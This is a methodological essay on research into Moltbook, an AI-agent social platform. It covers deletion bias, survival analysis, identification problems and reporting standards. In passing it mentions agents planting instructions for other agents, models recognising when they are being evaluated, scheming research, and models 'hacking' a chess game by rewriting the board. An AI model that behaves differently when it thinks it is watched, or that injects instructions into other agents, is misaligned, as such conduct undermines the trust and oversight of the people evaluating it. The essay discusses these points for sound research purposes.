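Nobody seems to have measured how deletions affect conclusions about Moltbook, but *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) did so for Twitter. Elmas used an archive that had saved a random 1% of tweets as they appeared and kept those that later vanished. In October 2021 he tried to retrieve the same tweets from Twitter. Of 3.48 million tweets from 2020 on all subjects, 61% were still available. The share was 70% for tweets about the iPhone and 15% for tweets about QAnon, a conspiracy theory whose promoters Twitter had banned in large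 numbers.

In the datasets from 2019 onwards, account suspensions caused 54% of the losses, deletions 34%, and users making their accounts private 10%.

The losses changed the apparent politics of the site. Elmas scored users from −5 to +5 based on whom they followed, with positive scores for those who leaned Republican. The average for the general sample fell from 0.15 to −0.23, so a researcher who collected the data late would have concluded that the sample leaned Democratic. He had scores for only 15% of the tweets, but the shift was in the same direction in almost every dataset he checked.

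Deletion can also make a discussion look more hostile. The share of QAnon tweets with negative sentiment was 6.6 percentage points higher among those that survived than in the original data, perhaps because Twitter had removed the believers but not their critics. Something similar could happen on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood of automated token messages, of which 305 were complaints. If the platform removed only the token messages, a later crawl would collect complaints about spam that was missing from the data.

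Some results change less than this. An earlier study by Zubiaga, which Elmas cites, found that on average 80% of the tweets about each of 30 events were still available, and that their text represented the original data well. Many of those events were uncontroversial. Elmas also re-collected 2.6 million tweets about immigration and found that 45.6% of those depicting immigrants as a threat had survived, compared with 65.5% of those depicting them as victims. "Threat" was still the more common theme among the surviving tweets, but its ratio to "victim" was about 30% lower than in the original data.

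### Accounts that stopped

Most Moltbook accounts were active only briefly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 49,891 of the 53,809 accounts with at least five posts or comments (92.7%) had become inactive by the end of the 40-day crawl. They also report a figure of 96.5%, which probably covers all 120,852 accounts. If so, excluding accounts with fewer than five posts or comments made dropout look slightly lower than it was.

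The definition of "stopped" has the opposite effect. An agent counts as stopped if it had been silent for more than two days when the crawl ended, so one that posts exactly once a week would have a 5 in 7 chance of being counted. Accounts that joined in the last two days could not count as stopped at all. Zerhoudi and colleagues contrast their result with Reddit communities, which keep 50–60% of new users beyond the first week. The two figures measure different things, so a fair comparison would apply the first-week test to both sites.

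Some accounts may also have stopped for technical reasons. The largest group was last active around 1–2 February, close to the outage and the reset of every access key. Their operators may never have installed a new key.

Price and colleagues report the shortest estimate of account lifetimes. In their 12-day sample, the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was 2.48 minutes. But 46.3% of the 15,082 accounts acted only once, so their lifetimes count as zero and pull the median close to zero. The median is considerably longer without them.

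| Last action at least this long after the first | All accounts | Accounts with two or more actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40.8% | 76% |
| 24 hours | 23.6% | 44% |
| 72 hours | 13.1% | 24% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published shares. Both columns are correct, but a study that requires at least two actions will describe a much more persistent population.

Missing posts also make accounts look short-lived. If agents write four posts each and a crawler has a 10% chance of capturing each post, 85% of the agents that appear in the data will appear with only one post. This may help explain why 67.6% of the posting accounts in the sample by Price and colleagues posted once, compared with 28.5% in the much larger archive by Gautam and colleagues. The archive also covers 78 days instead of 12, which gave accounts more time to post again. The 28.5% figure counts only posts,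 so some of these accounts may have written many comments.

Starting data collection late can leave some accounts out entirely. Gautam and colleagues began collecting comments several days after they began collecting posts, so an account that only commented, and stopped in January, was unlikely to be in their archive. Only 968 accounts in the archive appear solely as commenters, compared with 175,886 that posted. In the sample by Price and colleagues, 32.4% of accounts only commented, although some of them had probably written posts that the crawler missed.

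### Accounts still active at the end

When a crawl ends, researchers know only the minimum lifetime of accounts that are still active, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. It affects recent arrivals most because they have had the least time to be active. Price and colleagues grouped accounts by 12-hour periods of arrival and found that the average lifetime fell from 85 hours in the first group to 0.7 hours in the last. But the last group could not have been active for much more than 12 hours, so the decline is poor evidence that later agents were less persistent.

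Survival analysis handles this by counting each account only for as long as researchers could observe it. The standard Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of accounts still active at time *t* as

S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*),

where *nᵢ* is the number of accounts under observation at the start of period *i*, *dᵢ* is the number that stop during it, and ∏ means multiplying the results for all periods up to *t*.

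Suppose 600 accounts join three days before a crawl ends and 400 join one day before. In both groups, half stop during the first day and half of the rest stop over the next two days, so the true three-day survival rate is 25%. But the crawl observes only 150 of the 1,000 accounts surviving for three days, which looks like 15%. The Kaplan–Meier method calculates survival for each period separately. On the first day, 500 of the 1,000 accounts stop, so the survival rate is 0.5. The 200 remaining newcomers then drop out of the calculation because the crawl ended before they could be observed any longer. Of the other 300 accounts, 150 stop over the next two days, so the rate is again 0.5. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct 25%.

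The method assumes that late arrivals behave like earlier ones, which is doubtful on Moltbook, where accounts set up to post token messages arrived in waves. Researchers could reduce this problem by calculating a separate curve for each week's arrivals. They would also have to decide how long an account must be silent before it counts as having stopped, since one that has been quiet for two days may come back.

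### Studies of long-lived accounts

Many analyses need several posts per account. Li's timing method, for instance, originally required at least three. Such minimums are often unavoidable, but they limit the conclusions to accounts that kept posting.

Researchers can show how much excluding accounts matters by calculating the result with those accounts at both extremes. Gautam and colleagues gave accounts a risk score based on signs such as repeated posts and attempts to plant instructions for other agents. They classed 30% of the 125,692 scored accounts as high-risk or critical, but left out 50,194 accounts with fewer than two posts. The share among all posting accounts could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the excluded accounts were in those categories, to 50%, if all of them were.

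Filtering out short-lived agents can also prevent an error. Suppose 80% of agents stop within a day and their posts have a similarity of 0.40 to their profiles, while the other 20% continue and have a similarity of 0.50. The average is 0.42 on the first day and rises to 0.50 once the first group stops, although no agent has changed. Feng and colleagues avoided this error when they measured how agents drift from their profiles by following only agents that were active for at least seven days. The decline in similarity they found is therefore not a result of shorter-lived agents leaving, but it may not apply to those agents. Their test of drift after a popular post is even more selective, with 9,214 of 148,335 agents.

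### Overwritten and cleaned records

Even saved records can lose information. When the collector run by Gautam and colleagues fetches a post again, it replaces the old version without recording what changed. Researchers can see a post's latest vote count but not the count when another agent replied to it. The collector also overwrites agents' profiles, so a post from January may sit beside a description written in April.

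Feng and colleagues merged ten datasets and kept the history of votes, comment counts and karma, but for profile descriptions they generally kept the longest version, whatever its date. If an agent rewrote its profile, they may have measured drift by comparing its posts with the wrong description. Only 38.7% of their agents have a description, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues found one for 94.1% of agents, so most of the missing descriptions are probably gaps in the merged data.

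Removing a few records can matter if they are extreme. Price and colleagues left 16 posts out of their per-account analysis because the author's name was missing. These were 0.08% of all posts, but they had about 2 million upvotes, almost half as many as all the named accounts combined. Leaving them out was reasonable, since treating 16 unknown authors as one account would have exaggerated inequality. But the account ranking therefore omits whoever wrote some of the most upvoted posts.

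Brach and colleagues cleaned their data much more lightly. They masked personal data in 0.47% of text fields and removed 137 fields as spam or for containing blocked terms such as slurs. This would barely affect the average sentiment of posts, but it matters for research on slurs or leaked credentials. They replaced 48 suspected access keys and 140 suspected passwords with labelled placeholders, so researchers can still count them but cannot check whether they were real.

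Filtering had a larger effect on Zerhoudi and colleagues' toxicity results. They labelled about 2.5 million of the 8 million posts and comments they collected, and classed 27.6% of those they labelled as toxic, manipulative or malicious. If none of the unlabelled items belonged in those categories, the share of the full collection would be 8.6%.

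## What can public posts show about an agent's dispositions?

What agents publish on Moltbook depends on several factors, only one of which is the language model. Even a complete archive, including deleted posts, would therefore not show what a particular model tends to do.

### Why more posts don't solve the problem

In symbols, a disposition is the conditional probability

P(behaviour | model, operator's instructions, platform's instructions, feed, situation),

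where the bar means "given". Public data usually show only the behaviour and part of the feed. Archived copies of the platform's files fill in some of its instructions, though not which version an agent had saved. The operator's files are private and few agents name their model. Outsiders also can't see the rest of the situation, such as what the agent had been working on that day.

A crawl therefore gives an average over set-ups that researchers can't see. For agents that run model *m*, the average is

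observed rate = Σ P(behaviour | *m*, *c*) × P(*c* | *m*),

where *c* stands for everything except the model, and P(*c* | *m*) is the share of that model's posts written in set-up *c*. The first factor describes the model. The second describes who uses it and for what.

Suppose models A and B have identical dispositions. Each writes an alarming post 20% of the time when told to be provocative and 1% of the time when told to be useful. Suppose also that 80% of model A's operators tell it to be provocative, compared with 10% of model B's, and the rest tell it to be useful. If all agents post equally often, 16.2% of model A's posts are alarming (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1%), compared with 2.9% of model B's. Model A looks more than five times as alarming only because more of its operators ask for provocation.

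The table compares this case with one in which instructions have no effect and the models really do differ.

| | Alarming if told to be provocative | Alarming if told to be useful | Operators who want provocation | Alarming share in public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dispositions: model A | 20% | 1% | 80% | 16.2% |
| Same dispositions: model B | 20% | 1% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Different dispositions: model A | 16.2% | 16.2% | 80% | 16.2% |
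| Different dispositions: model B | 2.9% | 2.9% | 10% | 2.9% |

The last column is the same in both cases, which statisticians call an identification problem. A larger sample would measure 16.2% and 2.9% more precisely, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the two explanations.

Researchers who knew each agent's model and instructions could compare two models under the same instructions, but only if both models had received those instructions. If everyone who told their agent to be provocative chose model A, researchers would have no posts by model B under that instruction.

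Two studies of Moltbook found patterns in agents' posts but did not establish their cause. Li, Li and Zhou compared the first and second halves of agents' posting histories and found little change in meaning, especially among agents that posted a lot. Those agents seem steadier partly because averages over more posts vary less. The study attributed the steadiness to the agents' "underlying model or initial prompt", without saying which. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* found that a few accounts wrote most of the posts claiming a shared identity for AI agents. It acknowledges that its data can't distinguish accounts that campaign for a cause from accounts whose prompts or training favour such text.

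Public data can still set an upper limit on rare behaviour. Brach and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on about 229,000 posts, and anger was the main emotion in only 63 of them. If a tenth of the posts came from agents with no instructions about tone, and those agents wrote all 63 angry posts, anger would still be the main emotion in less than 0.3% of their posts. This limit assumes that the classifier recognises anger. It is also an average across models, so a little-used model could produce angry posts much more often. Researchers can calculate the limit without knowing any agent's instructions, but it holds only if the assumed share is no higher than the true one. They cannot use the same method to explain why a behaviour is common.

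### Four different claims

A striking post can lead people to make four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Agents have written posts like this | One authenticated example |
| A certain share of Moltbook posts are like this | A sample with known coverage and a classifier with known error rates |
| AI agents in general tend to write them | Agents from other platforms and uses, and a count of the occasions when they didn't |
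| A given model tends to write them | Repeated runs of that model with the instructions, feed and situation held fixed |

It is easy to mistake a fact about the words in agents' posts for a fact about the agents' dispositions. Holtz found that 68.1% of unique messages in Moltbook's first days contained an identity-related keyword, and took this to suggest that agents were "preoccupied" with their own nature. But his keywords include "think", "feel", "mind", "being" and "experience", so a message saying "I think this script works" would count. The word "consciousness" appeared in only about 6% of messages. Calling agents preoccupied is a claim about their dispositions, which goes beyond a count of the words used on Moltbook that week, and Holtz himself notes that his analysis can't determine the cause.

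Claims about agents in general are the hardest to support with Moltbook data because they require at least one other population of agents. Lu and colleagues found that a few accounts dominate group discussions on the site, but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the agents or Moltbook's feed is the cause. They would need to study a second AI platform that works differently, and no comparable one was available to them.

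Researchers could establish a claim about one model's dispositions in a laboratory, without using Moltbook posts. The claim could be true even if no agent on Moltbook had ever shown the behaviour.

### Emergence, prompting or imitation?

Commentators disagree about what the posts are evidence of. Some, including Yu-Zheng Lin and colleagues in their early 2026 study *Exploring Silicon-Based Societies*, see social structure emerging among the agents. Brach and colleagues cite the study as reporting that agents spontaneously build institutions and propose systems of governance and trade.

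Lee and colleagues cite a small laboratory experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025) in which populations of language models developed shared conventions and strong collective biases, even though the individual models were unbiased. The same could happen among thousands of agents on a public site.

Agents can propose a government much more easily than they can run one. Li, Li and Zhou found that the most influential accounts changed from day to day. When the researchers posted questions asking agents to name influential users or posts, the agents showed no consensus and often named ones that didn't exist. Some apparent customs also have a simpler source. Holtz took the phrase "my human" for a cultural norm, but it echoes the platform's instructions.

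The best test of whether a behavior emerges from interaction would be to run the same agents alone. If an isolated agent with the same instructions also drafts a constitution, interaction isn't needed to explain the constitutions on Moltbook. Many copies of one model could each produce the same idea independently, which would look like a shared culture.

Li argues instead that people drove the themes that went viral. Besides using the timing method, he notes that on average 91% of the text on these themes was in top-level posts, although comments made up two thirds of the items he collected. He reasons that an idea developing in conversation should appear in replies, whereas an operator who wants attention will start a new post.

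However, an agent that raises a subject unprompted would also start a new post, so the pattern doesn't distinguish people from models. Posts in Li's data also tend to be longer than comments, which gives them more chances to contain a keyword.

Even when an operator requests a post, the model's dispositions matter, because models differ in which requests they refuse. *When Agents Talk* describes a Moltbook agent as "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". It adds that an operator can configure an agent to manipulate others or send spam, and that the agent can do so at scale if its model lacks adequate safeguards.

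Others see the posts as imitation. Willison thinks agents are acting out stories from their training data, and The Economist suggested they may be mimicking social media posts in that data. This explanation needs few assumptions. If a model trained on decades of fiction about conscious machines and thousands of Reddit threads is told that it is an AI and shown a site that looks like Reddit, it is unsurprising that it writes about machine consciousness.

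The tone of the posts only partly fits the explanation that agents are imitating Reddit. Brach and colleagues classified 66.6% of posts as neutral, 19.5% as positive and 13.9% as negative, with little difference between communities. A faithful imitation of Reddit would be angrier and vary more by topic. Brach and colleagues also call the agents' behaviour mimicry, but they attribute the mild tone to the later stage of training that teaches models to be agreeable.

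In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had AI agents continue real Reddit discussions, some with no persona and some with personas based on actual Reddit users. The agents' comments were more positive, less toxic and more alike than people's. The average similarity between two comments was 0.541 for agents without personas, 0.458 for agents with them and 0.225 for humans. Moltbook discussions were even more positive and less toxic than those of the agents with personas. The mild tone therefore doesn't depend on Moltbook's rules or feed, although they might explain some of the difference between Moltbook and the agents with personas.

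Calling a post imitation also doesn't establish how likely the model is to write it again. A disposition learned from science fiction is still a disposition, and it could matter if the agent can also run programs. If imitation explains the behaviour, it should become rarer when the cues are removed. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same discussion on a site that doesn't resemble Reddit and never mentions AI.

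Lee and colleagues take the most cautious position. They consider Moltbook a strong example of scale and complexity, but find limited evidence that its agents make their own decisions or have stable objectives, because the prompts and incentives behind the posts aren't visible. The identification problem therefore applies to the whole population of agents. Their paper is conceptual and presents no new data, so it can show that public posts don't establish autonomy, but not that the agents lack it.

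For some purposes, autonomy may not matter. Someone predicting how much spam a site full of agents will produce can treat the operators as part of the system and measure the total. But someone predicting how the same models will behave with different operators has to consider how autonomous the agents were.

These explanations can all apply to one thread. An operator might ask for a manifesto, the model might borrow its style from fiction, and other agents might then develop it in ways nobody requested. Prompting and imitation are currently well-supported explanations for at least some posts. The evidence for emergence is weaker because nobody seems to have compared Moltbook's agents with copies of the same agents run in isolation.

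### Studies with a control

Adding a comparison group has changed the conclusions of several studies. Brach and colleagues studied how including Moltbook posts in training data might affect future models. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 posts at three strengths, then gave it TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Before this training, the model scored 0.366.

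| Training text | Weak training | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 0.231 | 0.212 | 0.187 |
| Reddit | 0.209 | 0.213 | 0.214 |

Training on agents' posts lowered truthfulness from 0.366 to 0.187, but training on the same number of Reddit posts lowered it nearly as much, and slightly more when the training was weak. The drop is therefore little evidence that agents' writing is unusually harmful. Brach and colleagues conclude that social media text in general lowers truthfulness, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this because they had no comparison with other kinds of text. Training a chat model on any large set of raw documents might have a similar effect.

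They also had another model score the answers for alignment with human values, on a scale up to 100. They report a consistent decline after training on Moltbook, but the scores don't support this. The original model scored 93.1, and the Moltbook versions scored 90.6, 80.0 and 92.5 as the training became stronger. The 80.0 score has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the Reddit version at that strength scored even lower, at 75.0.

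This experiment measured how training on the text affects a model, so it provides no direct evidence about the dispositions of the agents that wrote the text.

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* examined posts from 15 days in April and May 2026 to study when agents write as members of a group with shared interests. A language model checked posts for "strong identity claims", which had to refer to AI agents as a group and do at least two other things, such as contrasting agents with humans or stating what agents are owed. Such claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about legal and regulatory events, compared with 3.0% of 300 control posts that weren't about external events. If the posts were independent, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001).

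The posts weren't independent, though. Only 26 of the 227 authors made any strong claim, and two of them wrote 44% of the 78 claims. One author wrote 13 of the 28 claims about legal events. Without those 13, the rate for legal events would still be at least 6.7%, but a difference that size could easily depend on a few other prolific accounts. When the researchers allowed for repeated posts by the same authors, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.21).

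Because the posts were concentrated among a few authors, a sentence such as "agents respond to regulation by asserting a group identity" might describe one or two accounts. This concentration doesn't by itself show that operators were responsible, since those accounts could have used an unusual model. A second model confirmed only 19 of 50 posts that the first had labelled as strong claims, so the true rates could be much lower.

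Lu and colleagues use Moltbook data and experiments to argue that discussions on the site fail to develop because a few accounts dominate them, whatever the agents' abilities. To test this causal claim, they simulated 100 simple agents that followed fixed rules. When 5% of agents started with a new norm, it spread to about 91% of all agents if they met in pairs but to under 2% if they met in groups of three.

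The rules almost guarantee this result. In a pair, one adopter could convert its partner, but in a group of three, an agent could adopt the norm only if both others already had. The simulation shows that group structure can stop a norm from spreading under these rules, but not that language models follow them.

The researchers then had 22 language models discuss a proposed norm of stating a confidence level and using numbered points when discussing technical topics. Each agent had a persona, such as a careful researcher or a start-up founder who dislikes conventions. The researchers had assigned the agents to groups, so the structure of the groups was, unsurprisingly, nearly the same for every model. On Moltbook, however, agents can comment on any post they receive, so the models may help create the structure that Lu and colleagues treat as the cause.

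The differences between models are more relevant to dispositions. Under the same conditions, the share of agents that ended up supporting the norm ranged from almost none with GLM-5 to almost all with GPT-5.4. Claims about a particular model need this kind of evidence, but this result covers only one norm and relies on the agents' own ratings of their support. An agent could endorse the norm without following it.

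In the Moltbook part of the study, the researchers treat 52,723 agents with verified X accounts as evidence of a substantial human presence. They find that discussions look much the same among agents they consider fully autonomous. But a verified account shows only that somebody claimed the agent, not who writes its posts.

### Separating the model from the persona

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, come closest to measuring how much of an agent's behavior comes from its model. They gave each simulated agent the name, profile text and up to five earlier posts of a real Moltbook account. They rotated five small, openly available models across these personas, so that the same persona ran on different models. In each of the 214 simulations, 20 to 40 agents posted and commented on an artificial forum.

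A simple classifier based on words and letter patterns was 92% accurate at identifying which of the five models had written a post or comment, and 90% accurate for personas it hadn't encountered in training. It was only 33% accurate at identifying which of the 43 personas was used, though this was well above the 2% expected from guessing.

The model also affected how many comments an agent's posts attracted. In simulations with two models, the model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model matters more as more models are mixed together.

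The choice of models could explain some of that increase. gpt-oss-20b attracted unusually many comments and Magistral-Small unusually few. The two appeared together in every four-model simulation but, if the researchers ran each combination equally often, in only three in ten of the three-model simulations and one in ten of the two-model ones. Including both more often would increase the variation between models, regardless of how many models were mixed.

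The results also depend on how strong the personas are. The message length of Wilson and colleagues' Moltbook agents varied more between SOUL.md files than between models, but one of those files told its agent to speak rarely. Roytburg and Ippolito's agents had a short profile and some sample posts, which constrain the model less. The model's share of behaviour therefore depends on which models, instructions and behaviours a study compares.

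Using such a classifier to fill in the missing model names on Moltbook would be risky, because it had to choose among only five known models. Moltbook's agents use many more, including some that researchers may have no samples of, and the classifier would label each of those as one of the known models. Even if every label were correct, researchers still wouldn't know what instructions the operators gave their agents.

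### What tests can miss

Controlled tests can miss the situation that matters because their designers choose which situations to include. For example, a test of whether agents reveal secrets to an attacker might not cover an agent that publishes a password in an ordinary post, as some on Moltbook seem to have done. Holtz found one short phrase repeated tens of thousands of times and couldn't tell whether it was spam or a model stuck in a loop. A brief test might miss such repetition, whatever its cause.

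Agents on Moltbook also have more varied set-ups than most laboratories could create. Chakraborty and colleagues found a broader range of ideas there than in their simulation with personas, but a narrower range than among people on Reddit. They attribute the broader range to the variety of models, but the agents also had different operators, instructions and topics, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

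Tests can also mislead if a model recognises them and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. This ability makes good test results less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

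Agents on Moltbook have less reason to suspect a test, since most are in ordinary use. But they have an audience. Some of the site's best-known posts are about humans taking screenshots, and a model that knows people are watching may write for them. It might also treat the whole site as fiction. Public posts therefore may not show what the same agent would do in private.

Private usage data could help, because the company that runs a model knows which version replied and what instructions it received. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used an automated, privacy-preserving method to identify the values Claude expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. Some values appeared across many kinds of conversation, while others depended on the task. For example, Claude emphasised healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice and historical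 accuracy when discussing controversial events.

Such records include the conversations in which nothing unusual happened, so researchers can calculate how often a behaviour occurs out of the times it could have. But users still choose the model and the situation, so a raw comparison of two models would have the same problem as the comparison of models A and B. Outsiders usually can't check the results, because the conversations are confidential. Most of the data in that study came from people chatting with Claude, and it may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when a timer starts it and it reads posts by other agents.

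## What should a sound study do and report?

Researchers cannot go back and collect posts that have disappeared or instruction files that no one saved, so the quality of a study depends heavily on what they set up before they start collecting data.

No published standard seems to cover AI agent platforms, but two documents come close. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, Sen and colleagues, 2023) turns the total error framework into a questionnaire for people who collect data from online platforms. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, advises researchers who test whether AI models scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that conflict with what people want. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers wrote down the most impressive signs and didn't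 count the rest. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

The table lists eight standards in the order a study would need them. The guidance in the middle column comes from Fröhling and colleagues unless another source is cited.

| Standard | Published guidance | Inferred from faults in Moltbook studies |
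|---|---|---|
| Name the target population and the kind of claim | State the population | State the kind of claim, because word counts can pass for dispositions |
| Draw posts at random as they appear | Describe the sampling strategy | Make it random, because feeds favour some posts |
| Log failed requests | Say what data the collector missed | Keep a log, because an empty reply can mean a deleted post or a failed request |
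| Save votes and comment counts at fixed ages | None | Keep every count, because collectors overwrite old ones |
| Record the instruction files in force | Describe the platform's features and terms at the time | Save regular copies, because public archives leave gaps |
| Count by post, account and operator | Say what each record represents | Count all three, because one script can write thousands of posts |
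| Report a rate, its uncertainty and a control condition | Summerfield and colleagues recommend all three | None |
| Report what nobody can attribute | Say what information is missing | Calculate how much it could change the result |

### Setting up the collection

A study should define its population precisely enough to sample from it. Researchers measuring how common hostile posts are on Moltbook could sample all posts published in November, but they would have to say whether that includes posts marked "pending", which ordinary visitors may never see. To sample all agents, they would first have to decide whether an agent means an account, an operator or a model.

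Researchers should fix their definition of hostility before anyone reads the posts. Summerfield and colleagues criticise how one study defined a "hack" by models playing chess against a stronger program. The definition included attempts to rewrite the board, but also unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones. A definition of hostility can similarly include jokes, quotations and fiction that aren't hostile.

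To draw the sample, a collector can request the newest posts every minute or two and give each new post a random number before anyone looks at its text or votes. It then keeps each post whose number falls in the lowest 1% of the range. At October's rate of about 10,000 posts a day, this gives roughly 3,000 posts in 30 days. Ranking can't affect which posts are picked, but the collector still misses any that disappear before its next request.

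Each of the collector's requests should return at least one post that the previous request also returned. If it doesn't, the collector has probably fallen behind and missed some posts, and it should record the gap.

Price and colleagues couldn't tell whether an empty reply from the server meant a deleted post or a failed request. Logging the server's status codes would usually show which it was, because servers normally return 404 for a missing page and 429 for too many requests.

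A study should save each post's votes and comments at fixed ages, such as an hour, a day and a week after posting. Otherwise, a comparison between two posts may mostly reflect which is older. Eziz did this for replies, measuring the share of comments that received one within five minutes and within an hour. However, his rule includes a comment written just before the data end only if it got a reply, which slightly raises the rate. Leaving out every comment that he couldn't observe for the full five minutes or hour would fix this.

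The collector should store each observation separately, so that a new count doesn't replace an old one as it does in the Observatory Archive.

The platform's instruction files are short, so a program can easily download them every hour and save a copy whenever one changes. Researchers would then know when each change took effect, which Zerhoudi and colleagues had to estimate for the March checklist.

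### A worked example

Say that two people read all 3,000 posts and find no hostile ones. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of posts is hostile, the chance of finding none in *n* random posts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 3,000 posts, the limit is about 0.1%.

This limit applies to the posts published on Moltbook that month. A conclusion about operators in general is harder to support if the 3,000 posts come from 100 operators who account for 30 posts each. Posts by one operator's agents tend to be alike, as do posts by accounts that run the same model, so the same correction applies. Researchers have to divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of posts per operator and *r* is the correlation between posts by the same operator. If *r*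 is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The sample is then worth about 440 independent posts (3,000 / 6.8), and the upper limit rises to about 0.7%.

The researchers have to assume a value for *r*, because a sample with no hostile posts can't show whether such posts cluster. They should report the limit for several values of *r*.

| Correlation within operators | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit |
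|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 1,224 | 0.24% |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 441 | 0.68% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% |

In the last row, an operator's posts are either all hostile or all harmless, so the study has in effect observed only 100 cases.

For US health surveys, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) instead tells analysts to use the actual sample size when a count is zero and to flag the estimate for statistical review. That would give a limit of about 0.1% here and leave the reviewer to consider clustering. A Moltbook study should report the higher limits too, since one operator can produce a large share of the posts. This is consistent with NCHS's *Reliability of Estimates*, which includes the design effect and effective sample size among its measures of reliability.

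If the readers find a few hostile posts, the 3/*n* formula no longer applies. NCHS's *Health, United States* uses the Korn–Graubard interval, which accounts for the effective sample size and works well for percentages near zero.

Reading three posts from each of 1,000 operators would take no longer than reading 30 from each of 100, but it would reduce the design effect to 1.4 and the limit to 0.14%. To estimate the share of all posts, the researchers would then have to give more weight to operators who post more.

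These limits also assume the readers recognise every hostile post. If they catch only 80%, the 0.68% limit becomes 0.85% (0.68 / 0.8). Mixing known hostile posts into the sample would show how many the readers miss.

Finally, counting posts can give a very different result from counting accounts. The two accounts behind the "No more humans" flood of 31 January wrote 3.1% of the posts in one dataset, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 94 of their posts. Counting posts would make hostility look fairly common, even though these came from only two accounts, perhaps with a single operator.

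### Posts that nobody can attribute

Readers can tell that a post is hostile, but not whether the agent's operator asked for it. Suppose researchers can determine this from operators' files for 70% of posts, and 2% of those are hostile and unrequested. The other 30% might include no such posts or consist entirely of them. The overall rate is therefore between 1.4% (0.7 × 2%) and 31.4% (1.4% + 30%).

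These bounds are wide because they rest on no assumptions about the unattributed posts. Reading those posts can narrow the range. If only 3% of them are hostile, requested or not, at most 3% can be both hostile and unrequested, and the upper bound falls to 2.3% (1.4% + 0.3 × 3%).

A sensitivity analysis shows how different the missing posts would have to be to change the conclusion. If unrequested hostility is *k* times as common in the unattributed posts as in the rest, the overall rate is 1.4% + 0.6% × *k*. This is 2% if hostility is equally common in both groups (*k* = 1) and 5% if *k* = 6. Someone who claims that the overall rate is below 5% is therefore assuming that hostility is less than six times as common in posts from agents whose operators withhold their files. Readers can judge whether that assumption is plausible, which they can't do with a general warning about missing data.

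A small share of missing data can have little effect on overall rates but still prevent other analyses. Eziz reports that 906 of 223,317 comments (0.41%) had no author identifier, so they could change an overall rate by at most 0.41 percentage points. But they were concentrated in 254 threads where no commenter was identified, so Eziz could not tell who was talking to whom in those threads.

### What every crawler missed

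Two independent crawls can provide an estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. For example, crawl A finds 8,000 posts, crawl B finds 7,500, and 6,000 posts appear in both. A found 80% of B's posts, so its coverage of all posts is probably about 80%, and the total is about 10,000 (8,000 / 0.8). Together the crawls found 9,500 different posts, so they both missed about 500. The general formula is

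total = (posts in A × posts in B) / posts in both.

Repeating the calculation for hostile posts alone would be even more useful. If A contains only 60% of the hostile posts in B, A understates how hostile the site is, and the researchers can weight its hostile posts accordingly.

The method assumes that a post missed by one crawl is no more likely than others to be missed by the second. This is doubtful on Moltbook, because both crawls will miss posts that disappear within seconds, and a flood of spam can overwhelm both at once. If there were another 1,000 posts that neither crawl could catch, the estimate would still be 10,000 when the true total was 11,000, so the result is best treated as a minimum. Running the crawls on different schedules would help a little.

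Researchers may not need new crawls to try this. Brach and colleagues list several datasets that overlap in early February. Their own dataset keeps the original post IDs, so it should be possible to match its posts with those in the Observatory Archive.

### Experiments that complement observation

Researchers can learn more from agents they set up themselves. Wilson and colleagues knew the model and instructions of all thirteen agents they placed on Moltbook. For four of them, they varied whether the agent had to check each action before taking it and whether it kept a memory between sessions. Of the two agents that had to check their actions, the one without memory used 11 submolts and the one with memory used 4. The researchers suggest that an agent without memory doesn't develop a habit of returning to the same communities. But of the two that could act freely, the one without memory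 used 5 and the one with memory used 8. These differences could easily be chance because there was only one agent for each combination of settings, so a future study should run several identical agents for each.

The shared checklist also required every agent to comment on posts in every session, so the experiment shows how the agents wrote but not how often they would have chosen to stay silent.

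Researchers can also use known agents to test a crawler. The agents' operators have a complete list of what the agents tried to publish, so they can check how many posts reached the site and how many of those the crawler collected.

Another option is to replay the same feed to several models, with the same instructions, and count how often each one responds. Such a test needs a control, because a model may respond differently to an identical prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) saved the state of 30 games between AI agents at the start of each day, then replayed the days both with one player's wording changed and with no change. An effect of wording is convincing only if it is larger than the differences between unchanged replays.

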